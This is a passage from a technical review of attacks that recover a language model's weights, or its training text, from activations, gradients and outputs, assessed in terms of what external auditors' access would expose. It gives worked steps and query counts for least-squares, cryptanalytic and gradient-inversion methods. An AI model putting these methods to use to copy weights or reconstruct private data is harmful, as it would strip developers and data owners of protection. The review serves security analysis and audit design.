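*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) used least squares to recover weights from text classifiers. Each classifier had one small private layer on top of BERT, a language model that Google had published. BERT turned a sentence into 768 numbers, and the private layer turned those into scores for two or three labels, such as "positive" and "negative".

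The attackers ran their own copy of BERT to get the private layer's inputs, so nobody had to disclose any activations. The classifier returned log-probabilities. The layer had 768 inputs and a constant, so each label had 769 unknowns. After 769 queries, the attackers had a copy of a sentiment classifier that agreed with the original on every test sentence. A classifier with three labels took about twice as many queries as BERT had outputs. Ordinary sentences worked well as queries, which suggests that an auditor's normal test prompts would also be varied enough to solve for a matrix.

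Charnock and colleagues correctly cite this paper as an example of recovering a model's weights, but the private layer had only about 1,500 weights for two labels and 2,300 for three. BERT's roughly 110 million weights were already public.

The attack also worked perfectly only when the developer had left BERT unchanged, and classifiers built that way were poor. One got 75 per cent of sentiment questions right, and another got 43 per cent on a three-label task where guessing would get 33. Fine-tuning BERT along with the private layer raised these scores to 91 and 83 per cent. But the attackers' copy of BERT then no longer matched the developer's, and agreement fell to 83 per cent on the first task and 44 per cent on the second.

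Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did better when they first trained an imitation of the fine-tuned BERT on the classifier's answers. Solving for the last layer then added at most 4 percentage points of agreement over imitation alone. The paper is good evidence that the least-squares mathematics works, but it provides little evidence about how exposed a model is when all its layers are private.

### Whole models from shuffled activations

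Five years later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered weights of every main type from two complete language models. They attacked secure inference, which lets a customer use a company's model without the company seeing the customer's text or the customer seeing the model's weights. Cryptography can handle the matrix multiplications fairly quickly but is slow at the nonlinear steps. Some systems therefore send the activations to the customer's computer, which does the nonlinear steps unencrypted. The customer then sees the inputs and outputs of each matrix.

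These systems protect the weights by randomly shuffling the entries of each list every time. If the true list is (5, 1, 3), the customer might see (3, 5, 1) once and (1, 3, 5) the next time. The nonlinear steps still work, but the customer can't tell which entry belongs to which unknown.

Li and colleagues undid the shuffling by sending the same prompt repeatedly. The cryptographic software introduces small random rounding errors, so the activations differ slightly each time. Two runs might return (3.001, 5.000, 0.999) and (1.000, 3.000, 5.001), whose entries can be matched by size. At the software's default precision, the attackers' program matched more than 99 per cent of entries correctly. The small differences between the lists then supplied the independent equations.

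The rows and columns of the recovered matrices were still in an unknown order. This didn't affect the network's output, because the order was consistent from one layer to the next.

The two models were Pythia-70m and GPT-2, whose widest matrices have 2,048 and 3,072 inputs. The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and nearly 50,000 for GPT-2, about 16 times the theoretical minimum. The attackers needed the extra queries because repeating one prompt produces nearly identical inputs, which magnify rounding errors. At OpenAI's prices for ordinary queries with very short answers, each attack would have cost less than a dollar.

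In most matrices, the recovered weights differed from the true ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01. The effect on the copies shows up in their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the copies were clearly worse than the originals, but at most six minutes of fine-tuning made them nearly as good. A thief therefore doesn't need to recover every weight exactly.

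An auditor who could record the inputs and outputs of every matrix would have an easier task than Li and colleagues did. The auditor would have no shuffling to undo and could vary the prompts to avoid nearly identical inputs. However, both models were tiny by commercial standards, and Li and colleagues warn that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow. Some of that lost accuracy probably comes from repeating one prompt, so it is hard to say how much an auditor would still lose.

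They suggest keeping the normalisation steps encrypted, so that customers never see both the input and the output of any matrix, and write that this would make weight recovery impossible. It would stop least squares, but "impossible" is too strong because other attacks can recover several matrices at once from the inputs and outputs of a whole block.

### Hidden states between layers

A layer normalises the hidden state, applies attention and adds the result to the hidden state, then does the same with a feed-forward step. A recording of the hidden state before and after the layer leaves out the values computed in between.

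A layer with a single neuron shows why this matters. Let

y = x + 3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

For x = 0, 1 and 2, the outputs are 0, 4 and 11. An observer who knows the general form can subtract x, which leaves 0, 3 and 9 as the neuron's contribution. The neuron is off at 0, and its contribution rises by 6 between 1 and 2. At that slope, it must switch on at x = 0.5 to contribute 3 at x = 1. Three recordings are therefore enough to work out the neuron's contribution for any input.

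With 28,672 neurons, each recording comes from a different mixture of active neurons, and the observer doesn't know which ones they are, so the equations no longer form one linear system. The observer has to guess the weights, compare the result with the recordings and adjust the guess, much as in ordinary training. This search can get stuck on weights that fit poorly, or on weights that fit the recorded text but behave differently on other text.

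Attackers can do better if they can choose the activations that enter a block. Most current models use smooth nonlinear functions, so a neuron's output curves gradually. In a simple feed-forward step, each neuron makes the output curve only along the direction of its input weights. An attacker can work out those directions by changing the input slightly in many directions and measuring how the output curves.

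Hasan and Vassilev (2026) did this with small image classifiers in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. For a block with 64 inputs, they used 8,193 queries to recover the neurons' directions with an average alignment of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the nonlinear function, where 1 would be perfect. They then kept these directions fixed and fitted the remaining weights. When the copied block replaced the original, the classifier gave the same answer as before for more than 92 per cent of images.

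The number of queries grows with the square of the input size, so a block with 8,192 inputs would need about 134 million queries. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack at first, but measuring over larger changes restored the alignment to above 0.9, so a developer can't rely on a little noise to protect a block.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked feed-forward blocks from real language models. These blocks multiply the results of two entry matrices, which makes the matrices harder to separate. Shi and Fu compared the outputs for x and −x, which let them work out the size and the sign of each neuron's weights separately.

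The full attack took about 28 million queries per layer on three layers of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters. It recovered the weights for all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs, and the copy's median error was well below 0.001 per cent. Someone who could read the activations entering and leaving every matrix in the same block would need only 3,072 tokens, about 9,000 times fewer.

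Those results relied on more precise arithmetic than commercial models normally use. In four tests at lower precision, the median error ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 per cent, and none of the copies matched every stored weight. Shi and Fu point out that API customers can't carry out the attack.

Low-precision rounding hides the effect of very small changes, so in their attack on a complete layer, Zheng and colleagues first trained an oversized network to imitate the feed-forward step, then calculated the curvature from that network instead of measuring it. Attacking their largest layers, with roughly 1 million weights, took 0.25 to 0.5 queries per weight. At the lower rate, one layer of Llama 3 70B would take more than 200 million queries, although nobody has shown that the rate would hold at that size.

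All three attacks need inputs that the attacker chooses, so an auditor who only reads hidden states from ordinary prompts can't carry them out. But researchers often study models by overwriting the hidden state at one layer and watching what happens later, and an auditor with that permission could try these attacks. Permission to overwrite activations can therefore matter as much to a developer as permission to read them.

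### Attention matrices and their products

An attention layer calculates a score that determines how much one token draws on another. The query matrix transforms one token's activations, the key matrix transforms the other's, and the layer multiplies the results. Suppose each token has just one activation, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3. The score for activations x and x′ is then 2x × 3x′, or 6xx′. A query weight of 1 and a key weight of 6 would give the same score.

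An observer can learn only the product of the query and key matrices from the scores, unless they also see the queries and keys, which let them solve for each matrix separately. The value and output matrices also combine into a product when the numbers between them are hidden. Zheng and colleagues therefore try to recover only the products. These are enough for a working copy, so the developer isn't protected by the fact that the individual matrices can't be recovered.

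Hiding the queries and keys can make the calculation much harder, however. Li and colleagues considered a version of secure inference that does this. In GPT-2, the product of the query and key matrices for a single attention head then has 768 × 768, or 589,824, unknowns, which the observer has to solve for together instead of one row at a time. They left this problem to future work. They did recover the products of the value and output matrices, to within 0.004 of the true values in Pythia-70m and 0.14 in GPT-2.

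### Recordings from only a few layers

Many audits don't need recordings from every layer. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained got most of their benefit from a single layer. An auditor who saved one hidden state per query from the middle of a large model would have millions of numbers but no matching outputs, so they couldn't determine any of the model's matrices from those numbers alone.

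The two ends of the model are exceptions. Before the first layer, a token's hidden state is usually its row in the embedding table, so anyone who reads it is copying weights. In the largest LLaMA model, reading this hidden state once for each of the 32,000 tokens would reveal 262 million weights.

At the other end of the model, the output matrix turns the final hidden state into the logits. Someone who has both for about 8,192 tokens can calculate the developer's actual matrix, not just a version in unknown coordinates. A developer might judge a request for either one harmless and miss that together they reveal the matrix.

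A few recovered layers may not be worth much without the rest. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a system for a related case, in which strangers train a model together, each holding only some of its layers. The software regularly changes the coordinates that neighbouring layers use to communicate, so layers collected at different times don't fit together.

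In one test, an attacker had every layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but the layers' coordinates didn't match. The assembled model performed about as badly as one with random weights. Fine-tuning it to a reasonable standard took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to train it from scratch. A rival with only some of a model's layers might likewise have to redo much of the training, although the experiment didn't test that.

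Long and colleagues also identify a weakness in their scheme. An attacker who records the activations for the same inputs before and after a change of coordinates can use least squares to find the conversion between the two coordinate systems. The attacker could then join the layers without retraining.

### Testing the advocates' concession

Casper and colleagues conceded that an auditor might reconstruct weights from the products of weights and activations. One token is enough, as long as none of its activations is zero. But a matrix with 235 million weights produces 235 million products for every token, so an auditor who requested all of them would in effect be requesting the matrix.

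An observer who records ordinary activations on both sides of a matrix can also recover its weights, but this takes as many tokens as x has entries, rather than one. It takes more because the matrix adds the products together, so the observer sees only their sum. In the two-by-two example, the observer sees an output of 4, not the two products of 2 that make it up. The concession is therefore correct, but it should also cover any request to record both the input and the output of the same matrix.

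This creates a problem for the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues propose, because an auditor who can save any activations can calculate the parameters without copying them. The developer can allow unrestricted analysis on its own servers but must then restrict what the auditor takes away.

Casper and colleagues also wrote that sharing a small subset of weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk. The evidence mostly supports them. One of the largest matrices in Llama 3 70B holds about a third of 1 per cent of the model's weights and can't run on its own. But someone with the same access at every matrix can recover the whole model from the same few dozen answers.

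### Recovering text from activations

Activations can also reveal the text that a model was processing. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) ran the model on possible first tokens until one produced the recorded hidden state, then repeated this for each later token. This works because a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. For two open models, the attack recovered at least 99.7 per cent of prompts exactly at every layer tested. The prompts had up to 50 tokens, and each typically took about two minutes to recover.

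That attack requires the model's weights, which an auditor of a closed model doesn't have. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second model to translate hidden states back into text. To train it, the attacker must be able to collect hidden states for their own texts. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the reconstruction scored 81.6 out of 100 for matching the original tokens. One attacker Dong and colleagues consider is a safety auditor who secretly keeps the activations.

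Auditors who wrote the prompts themselves would learn nothing new from this. It matters if a developer shares activations from customers' conversations after removing the text, or adds confidential instructions to the auditor's prompts. In both cases, the developer should protect the activations as carefully as the text.

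## Whether gradients give away the weights

When a single matrix lies between two points in a model, the gradient from one point to the other is a row of that matrix, so anyone who receives the gradient also receives those weights. A gradient through many layers mixes the weights of every layer, and researchers have separated those weights only in small networks. Parameter gradients consist of activations and error signals, so they reveal weights only indirectly.

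### Linear models and two-layer networks

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs measures how much the output changes per unit change in each input, which is that input's weight. If the weights are (2, −1, 4), the gradient is (2, −1, 4) whatever the inputs are, so one gradient reveals the whole model, while someone who sees only outputs needs one query per weight.

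*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies companies that explain a model's decisions by showing which parts of the input mattered most. Many explanation methods measure this with an input gradient. The paper starts with a linear model, whose input gradient is its weights. Using a sigmoid to turn the output into a probability f doesn't hide the weights, because the gradient is then the weights multiplied by f(1 − f). If f is 0.8 and one entry of the gradient is 0.32, the corresponding weight is 0.32 / 0.16 = 2.

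Their main result concerns networks with one layer of neurons, each of which replaces a negative result with zero. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

f(x) = 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3 × max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At x = (1, 2) only the first neuron is on, and the gradient is 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). At x = (2, 1) both are on, and the gradient is (2, 2) + 3 × (1, −1) = (5, −1). Moving from the first point to the second, the gradient stays constant until x₁ equals x₂. There the second neuron switches on and the gradient jumps by (3, −3), which is that neuron's input weights (1, −1) multiplied by its output weight 3.

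However, the jump doesn't determine the sign of the weights, because a neuron computing 3 × max(0, x₂ − x₁) would switch off at the same place and cause the same jump.

Milli and colleagues turn this into an attack with four steps:

1. Compare the gradients at two points on a random line. If they differ, at least one neuron switches between the points.
2. Halve the interval repeatedly until it almost certainly contains a single switch, then subtract one gradient from the other.
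3. Continue along the line until every neuron has produced a jump.
4. Work out the signs by solving a set of linear equations based on the network's ordinary outputs.

For a network with d inputs and h neurons, the attack takes on the order of h log h queries, while an attacker without gradients needs at least on the order of dh. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons takes about 10,000 queries with gradients and at least a million without.

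An attacker needs fewer queries with gradients because each gradient has d entries, while an ordinary output of this network is one number. The attacker still has to receive about as many numbers as there are weights. A developer that counted an auditor's queries but not the numbers in each reply would therefore underestimate what gradients reveal.

The proof also assumes that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', which cannot hold if a layer has more neurons than inputs. Language models usually have such layers. For example, each feed-forward layer in Llama 3 70B has 28,672 neurons and 8,192 inputs.

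### Copying image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a new network to match the target's outputs and gradients, and compared it with one trained to match only the outputs. The targets classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | 784 |
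| MNIST, small convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, the same type of network | 100 | 10,000 |

Gradients helped less as the networks became more complex. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, they cut the queries needed to reach 75 per cent accuracy by a factor of only about ten. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients hardly helped. Any estimate of the factor for language models would be a guess.

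Averaging each gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image, a common way of making explanations clearer, left the attack about as effective. The attack also worked without realistic images. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a digit classifier that was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for one produced by 10,000 ordinary queries.

These experiments measured how well the copy performed the original model's task, not whether their weights matched. They show that gradients make a model easier to imitate, which is a weaker result than the exact recovery of weights in the two-layer case.

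### The output matrix, one row at a time

A language model has one linear step that is easy to reach, the output matrix W. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final hidden state is that token's row of W, which is (2, 1) for "Paris" in the earlier example.

Logits alone leave the coordinates of W unknown. Gradients reveal the actual entries of W in the developer's own coordinates. A single prompt is enough, but the auditor has to request a separate gradient for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

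How much an audit reveals therefore depends on how many tokens' scores the auditor differentiates. A test that compares "yes" with "no" reveals two rows, or 16,384 of the matrix's 262 million weights.

If the auditor differentiates log-probabilities instead of logits, each gradient is the token's row of W minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. For "Paris" this gives (0.15, 0) and for "Lyon" (−0.85, 0). The difference, (1, 0), is still the exact difference between the two rows. The auditor therefore learns W except for one unknown vector added to every row, which never affects the model's probabilities.

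The second detail is that a gradient taken before the final normalisation step lacks the part of the row that points along the hidden state, because changing the hidden state's length at that stage has almost no effect on the logits. The auditor can get the missing part from the gradient for another prompt whose hidden state points in a different direction.

### Gradients inside the model

The same rule applies to every matrix in the model. If g is the gradient of a score at the outputs of a matrix W, the gradient at its inputs is Wᵀg. With the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3) from the previous section, g = (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and g = (1, 1) gives (1, 4). Someone who records gradients on both sides of a matrix gets linear equations for its weights and can solve them by least squares, as with activations.

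The number of tokens needed is different, though. Recovering a matrix from activations takes as many tokens as the matrix has inputs, while recovering it from gradients takes as many as it has outputs. A feed-forward entry matrix in Llama 3 70B therefore takes 28,672 gradients instead of 8,192 activations, and for the exit matrix the figures are reversed. A developer that blocked activations at these points but allowed gradients would gain little protection.

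The gradient passes through several nonlinear steps between whole layers. Smooth neurons cause no sudden jumps in the gradient, so an attacker has to measure curvature instead, which is how fast the gradient changes with the input.

Shi and Fu's attacker had no gradients and estimated curvature from ordinary outputs, using four queries for each value. Subtracting two gradients taken at nearby points would give a whole row of these values for one output, so two gradients could replace about 4,096 queries for a block with 1,024 inputs. Shi and Fu's query counts therefore probably overstate the work for an auditor who has gradients and can also overwrite hidden states.

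### Gradients at the token embeddings

One common use of gradients is to show which words in a prompt influenced an answer. An auditor doing this needs gradients only at the token embeddings, where the text enters the model.

The gradient of a single logit with respect to the last token's embedding reveals the model's width, because it has as many entries as the embedding. The gradients of all the logits for one prompt form the matrix WJ, where W is the output matrix and J is the square matrix that describes how small changes in that embedding alter the final hidden state. If J is invertible, WJ reveals W up to a change of coordinates, which is the same information an attacker gets from the full logits of thousands of prompts.

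Gradients don't give the weights of the layers in between. J combines the effects of every layer and changes with each prompt. For the largest LLaMA model, J has 67 million entries, so about 1,000 prompts would supply as many numbers as the model has weights. But the equations are nonlinear in the weights, and having enough of them doesn't provide a way to solve them. The search that Milli and colleagues used won't work because it needs neurons that switch abruptly and inputs that can move smoothly along a line, and an auditor who can send only real tokens has neither.

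A developer can reduce the exposure much further without making the test useless. An auditor can score a token's influence by multiplying each entry of its gradient by the matching entry of its embedding and adding up the products. If the server did this calculation and returned only the scores, a 500-token prompt would produce 500 numbers instead of about 4 million. The server shouldn't return the separate products alongside the gradient, because dividing each product by its gradient entry gives the embedding, which is a row of the model's weights.

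### What a parameter gradient contains

For a matrix that computes y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

δxᵀ

where x is the list of activations entering the matrix and δ is the error signal, the gradient of the loss at the matrix's outputs. Each entry of the result is one error multiplied by one activation. The weights themselves don't appear.

In the "Paris" example, x is the hidden state (2, 1). The error signal is the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability, which gives (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016). A different W that produced the same hidden state and the same probabilities would give the same gradient.

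But someone who also knows the loss can work backwards. A loss of 0.14 means the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.867, so the error for that token was −0.133. Dividing the "Paris" row of the gradient by −0.133 gives the hidden state, (2, 1). The other rows then give the other tokens' errors, and so their probabilities. After about 8,192 varied tokens, an attacker could calculate the largest LLaMA model's output matrix from the hidden states and log-probabilities, apart from the same harmless shift as before.

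Limits on data would have to allow for compression. A parameter gradient for this matrix has 262 million entries, but for a single token, each entry is the product of one of 32,000 errors and one of 8,192 activations. A thief could store just those 40,192 numbers instead of the full gradient.

This calculation requires a separate gradient for each token. Developers normally add up the gradients for a batch of text, which mixes the activations and errors of many tokens and makes them much harder to separate. The summed gradient may still leak the text.

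Parameter gradients are more directly useful to someone who already has the starting weights. If a developer fine-tuned a public model, an outsider could reach nearly the same final weights by repeating the updates. The outsider would need the gradient from every training step and the settings that determine the size of each update.

Charnock and colleagues cited Milli and colleagues as evidence that white-box access can expose a model's parameters. The claim is correct for input gradients, the only kind Milli and colleagues studied. If Charnock and colleagues meant parameter gradients, they need a different argument.

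### Extraction without gradients

An attacker who isn't given gradients can estimate them. If raising one input by 0.001 raises the output from 5.000 to 5.002, the slope is about 2. Repeating this for every input gives the whole gradient and takes one query per input, plus one for the starting point. Milli and colleagues show that their attack still works with gradients estimated this way, using on the order of dh log h queries.

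The estimate depends on precise outputs. If the software rounded both outputs to 5.00, the slope would appear to be zero. A larger step would produce a difference that is still visible after rounding, but other neurons might switch on or off between the two inputs.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's 2020 attack used such small differences to recover deeper networks one layer at a time. The attacker finds inputs at which a neuron switches on or off, measures the slope of the network's output on either side, and calculates the neuron's weights up to sign and scale. After recovering a layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next one and repeat the process. The largest network they attacked had about 100,000 parameters but only 128 neurons.

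Finding the signs was the slow part because it took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved this in 2024 and, as Shi and Fu report, extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters. Deeper networks were still hard to extract. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) traced this to two errors that get worse with depth: attackers often had too few independent equations, and they mistook switches in later layers for switches in the layer they were attacking. Correcting these errors extended practical attacks from three hidden layers to eight.

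All these attacks used the network's exact scores. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the winning label alone can be enough. Their attack recovered networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours on one processor core, but the number of queries it needs can double with each extra neuron.

Another team proposed a much faster method in 2025, but Ito, Miura and Todo questioned whether it was as fast as it appeared in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). One difficulty, according to *Normal Alignment* (2026), is that the method is only slightly better than chance at finding signs in deep layers. It can therefore get many of them wrong, and correcting them can again take exponential time.

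In September 2026, the same three researchers carried out a complete attack using only labels (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They extracted trained image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals for more than 98 per cent of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on real images.

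For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a label is text without log-probabilities, which every customer gets. But Ito, Miura and Todo assume an attacker who can submit any list of numbers, knows the architecture, and attacks a network that calculates at high precision. API customers can't submit arbitrary lists of numbers, and developers don't publish the architecture.

### Attention and complete layers

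The attacks described so far don't work on attention, which has no sharp switches and compares tokens with one another. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) showed that smooth neurons don't effectively protect a network. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, January 2026) proved that an attacker can recover a single attention head exactly.

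The method is easy to follow when each token is a single number. Suppose the head has a value weight v = 2 and a score weight w = 1.1, both secret.

1. Send the single token 1. It can draw only on itself, so the output is 1 × v = 2, which reveals v.
2. Send the tokens 2 and 1. Their values are 4 and 2, and the output is 3.5, so the head must have given the first token a share of 0.75.
3. Convert the share back into a difference in scores. The logarithm of 0.75 / 0.25 is 1.1, which is w.

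For tokens with d entries, this method takes d queries to recover the value weights and d² to recover the score weights. At a width of d = 8,192, that would be about 67 million queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues also describe a version that needs fewer queries for heads that use only a small part of the width, which most heads do.

Real models run many heads in parallel and add up their outputs. If two heads have identical score weights, their value weights always appear as a sum, and no query can separate them. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) therefore recover an equivalent set of heads instead of the original ones. They tested this on a model with six heads and a width of 8.

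*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates the heads by repeating one token more and more times. As the repeats increase, attention to another token falls at a different rate in each head, and the attacker can work out the separate rates from the total. With H heads and width d, the method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 17 billion per layer for 64 heads and a width of 8,192. The proof assumes unrounded outputs.

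Zheng and colleagues avoided much of this work in their December 2026 attack on a complete layer. They started with sequences whose last token was all zeros, which made every attention score equal and reduced attention to a plain average. From these they learned the combined value weights of all the heads. This let them calculate what enters the feed-forward step when the input is a single token, so they sent single tokens to recover that step. They then worked back from the layer's output to the attention output and separated the heads. Finally, they adjusted all the weights together to fit the recorded outputs.

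All 72 of their runs succeeded. The copied layers' outputs differed from the originals by at most 0.00006 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic, and by 0.11 and 0.82 per cent in two 16-bit formats. By contrast, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding outputs to the nearest half-billionth completely stopped the 2020 attack.

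### How far this is from a commercial model

| Attack | Largest target | What the attacker sees | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | 100,000 parameters | Output scores | 64-bit |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 100,000 parameters | Label only | 64-bit |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2026 | Attention only, width 8, six heads | One number per query | 64-bit |
| Ito and colleagues, September 2026 | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label only | High |
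| Zheng and colleagues, December 2026 | One complete layer, 1 million parameters | Vector for the last token | 16-bit to 64-bit |

One layer of Llama 3 70B has about 856 million weights, roughly 800 times as many as the largest layer that Zheng and colleagues recovered. The whole model is about 67,000 times as large as the recovered layer, and GPT-5.5, which Li estimates has 4.7 trillion parameters, would be more than 4 million times as large.

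Size may be less of an obstacle than these ratios suggest, because the number of queries in Zheng and colleagues' attack grows more slowly than the number of weights. For a layer with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, their published formula gives about 31 million queries, far fewer than the 200 million that a constant number of queries per weight would give. But each reply would contain 8,192 numbers, so the attacker would receive 256 billion numbers, about 300 times the number of weights in the layer. A limit on outgoing data would therefore stop this attack much sooner than it would stop direct copying of the layer.

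The experiments also left out several features of commercial models. Zheng and colleagues used random weights, which may be easier or harder to recover than trained ones. Their layers had no positional encoding, which marks the order of tokens, and did not share keys and values between heads, which many recent models do to save memory. They list all three as future work.

The larger gap is between access to one layer and access to an API, because API customers can't send or read vectors. Shi and Fu say nobody has worked out how to deduce an inner block's responses from a model's final outputs. An auditor who is allowed to overwrite the hidden state before a layer and read it afterwards doesn't have to solve that problem, so for this kind of attack the auditor would have access that no customer can get.

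## Whether gradients give away the training data

A parameter gradient reveals little about a model's weights directly, but it can reveal the text that produced it. Researchers discovered this in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each hospital, for example, computes a gradient on its own records and sends only the gradient to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues showed that the server could still reconstruct such data, using a method called gradient inversion. Their program started with random data, computed the gradient that data would produce, and adjusted the data until its gradient matched the real one.

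### From one example to a batch

For a matrix with inputs x and error signal δ, the gradient is δxᵀ. If x = (3, 1, 2) and δ = (0.5, −0.2), the gradient's rows are (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and (−0.6, −0.2, −0.4). Both are multiples of x, so the server can recover x except for its scale. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the gradient for those constants is δ itself, and the server can divide the first row by 0.5 to recover x exactly.

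*Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) proves that the summed gradient of a batch can determine every example in it if the network is wide enough. The proof covers simple networks without attention. It uses random weights, so the leak doesn't depend on the model having memorised anything.

The early attacks struggled with text, which a program can't adjust gradually, and worked only on short passages in small batches.

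### How DAGER finds the tokens

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difficulty can help an attacker. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker can test them all.

Suppose each embedding has three numbers: "cat" is (1, 0, 1), "sat" is (0, 1, 1) and "dog" is (1, 1, 0). The secret text is "cat sat", and its gradient has the rows (1, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 1). Each row is a mixture of the embeddings for "cat" and "sat", in proportions the attacker doesn't know. But in both rows the third number is the sum of the first two, and the same is true of any mixture of the rows. The embeddings for "cat" and "sat" also have this property, but the one for "dog" doesn't, so the attacker can rule out "dog".

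If the text had contained a third token with an independent embedding, the pattern would have disappeared and every token would have passed the test. The method therefore works only when the number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the model's hidden dimension.

DAGER runs this test on the gradient of an attention matrix in the first layer, whose inputs are the token embeddings. It finds the order of the tokens using the second layer, where a token's hidden state also depends on the tokens before it. The attacker extends a text by one candidate token at a time and keeps the extensions whose hidden states pass the same test.

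Petrov and colleagues measured how many words of the original text the method recovered. These are their scores out of 100 for sentences from film reviews:

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | Llama 2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0 | 99.7 |

The best earlier method scored 6.8 on GPT-2 with only eight sentences in a batch. DAGER failed on GPT-2 once a batch had too many tokens for the model's width, but it still recovered almost everything from the wider Llama model at 128 sentences. All else being equal, larger models are more exposed to this attack.

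The attacker needs the embedding table and the first layer's weights to run the tests. Participants in federated learning have the whole model, but an auditor of a closed model normally doesn't. An auditor who had recovered those weights from activations could use them to run the tests.

### Noisier gradients and larger batches

DAGER's test gives a yes or no for each token, so small errors in the gradient can make it fail. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead search for the embeddings that best fit the gradient. They tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B with 16-token texts, adding random noise to the gradients. For a single text, TIGER scored 98.8 without noise and 71.1 at the highest noise level tested. For eight texts, its score fell from 92.2 to 19.4. DAGER recovered nothing once there was any noise. A developer could have trained with this much noise, since the model's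 accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed until the noise was more than ten times stronger.

The two papers report different results for low-precision arithmetic. Petrov and colleagues reported scores above 99 for two Llama models at 16-bit precision, but in Kalikman and colleagues' tests DAGER scored zero on 16-bit gradients, while TIGER scored 94.5. The tests used different models and different cut-offs for the yes-or-no decision, which might explain the difference. Either way, rounding gradients to 16 bits doesn't protect the text.

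By November 2026, researchers had also exceeded the limit set by the hidden dimension. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with the gradient of the embedding table. In models that use separate matrices for input and output, this gradient is zero except in the rows of tokens that occurred in the text, so attackers can see which tokens the batch contains without any calculation. They then build candidate sentences from those tokens and check each against the gradient. They subtract the contribution of each confirmed sentence, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

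In one test with 128 sentences, the first pass recovered 51 and repeated subtraction brought the total to 100. At best, the method recovered 80.2 per cent of sentences exactly, in batches with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Recovery fell towards zero as batches grew further. The method works fully only on models that run attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, which many models don't. Adding noise to the gradient stopped the attack at every noise level tested, but limiting the gradient's size made no difference.

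### Which gradients would expose a developer's data

An auditor who asks for gradients usually supplies the text. Inverting the gradient returns that same text, because the x in the gradient δxᵀ holds the activations for it. The training set affects the gradient only through the weights. In most audits, then, gradient inversion doesn't threaten the developer's data.

How much a developer's saved training gradients reveal depends on the batch. Developers often pre-train large models on batches of millions of tokens. A batch of 4 million tokens is nearly 500 times a hidden dimension of 8,192, far beyond anything these attacks have handled. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches, and its data may include customers' documents or examples that experts wrote for the developer. Gradients saved separately for each example would reveal the most.

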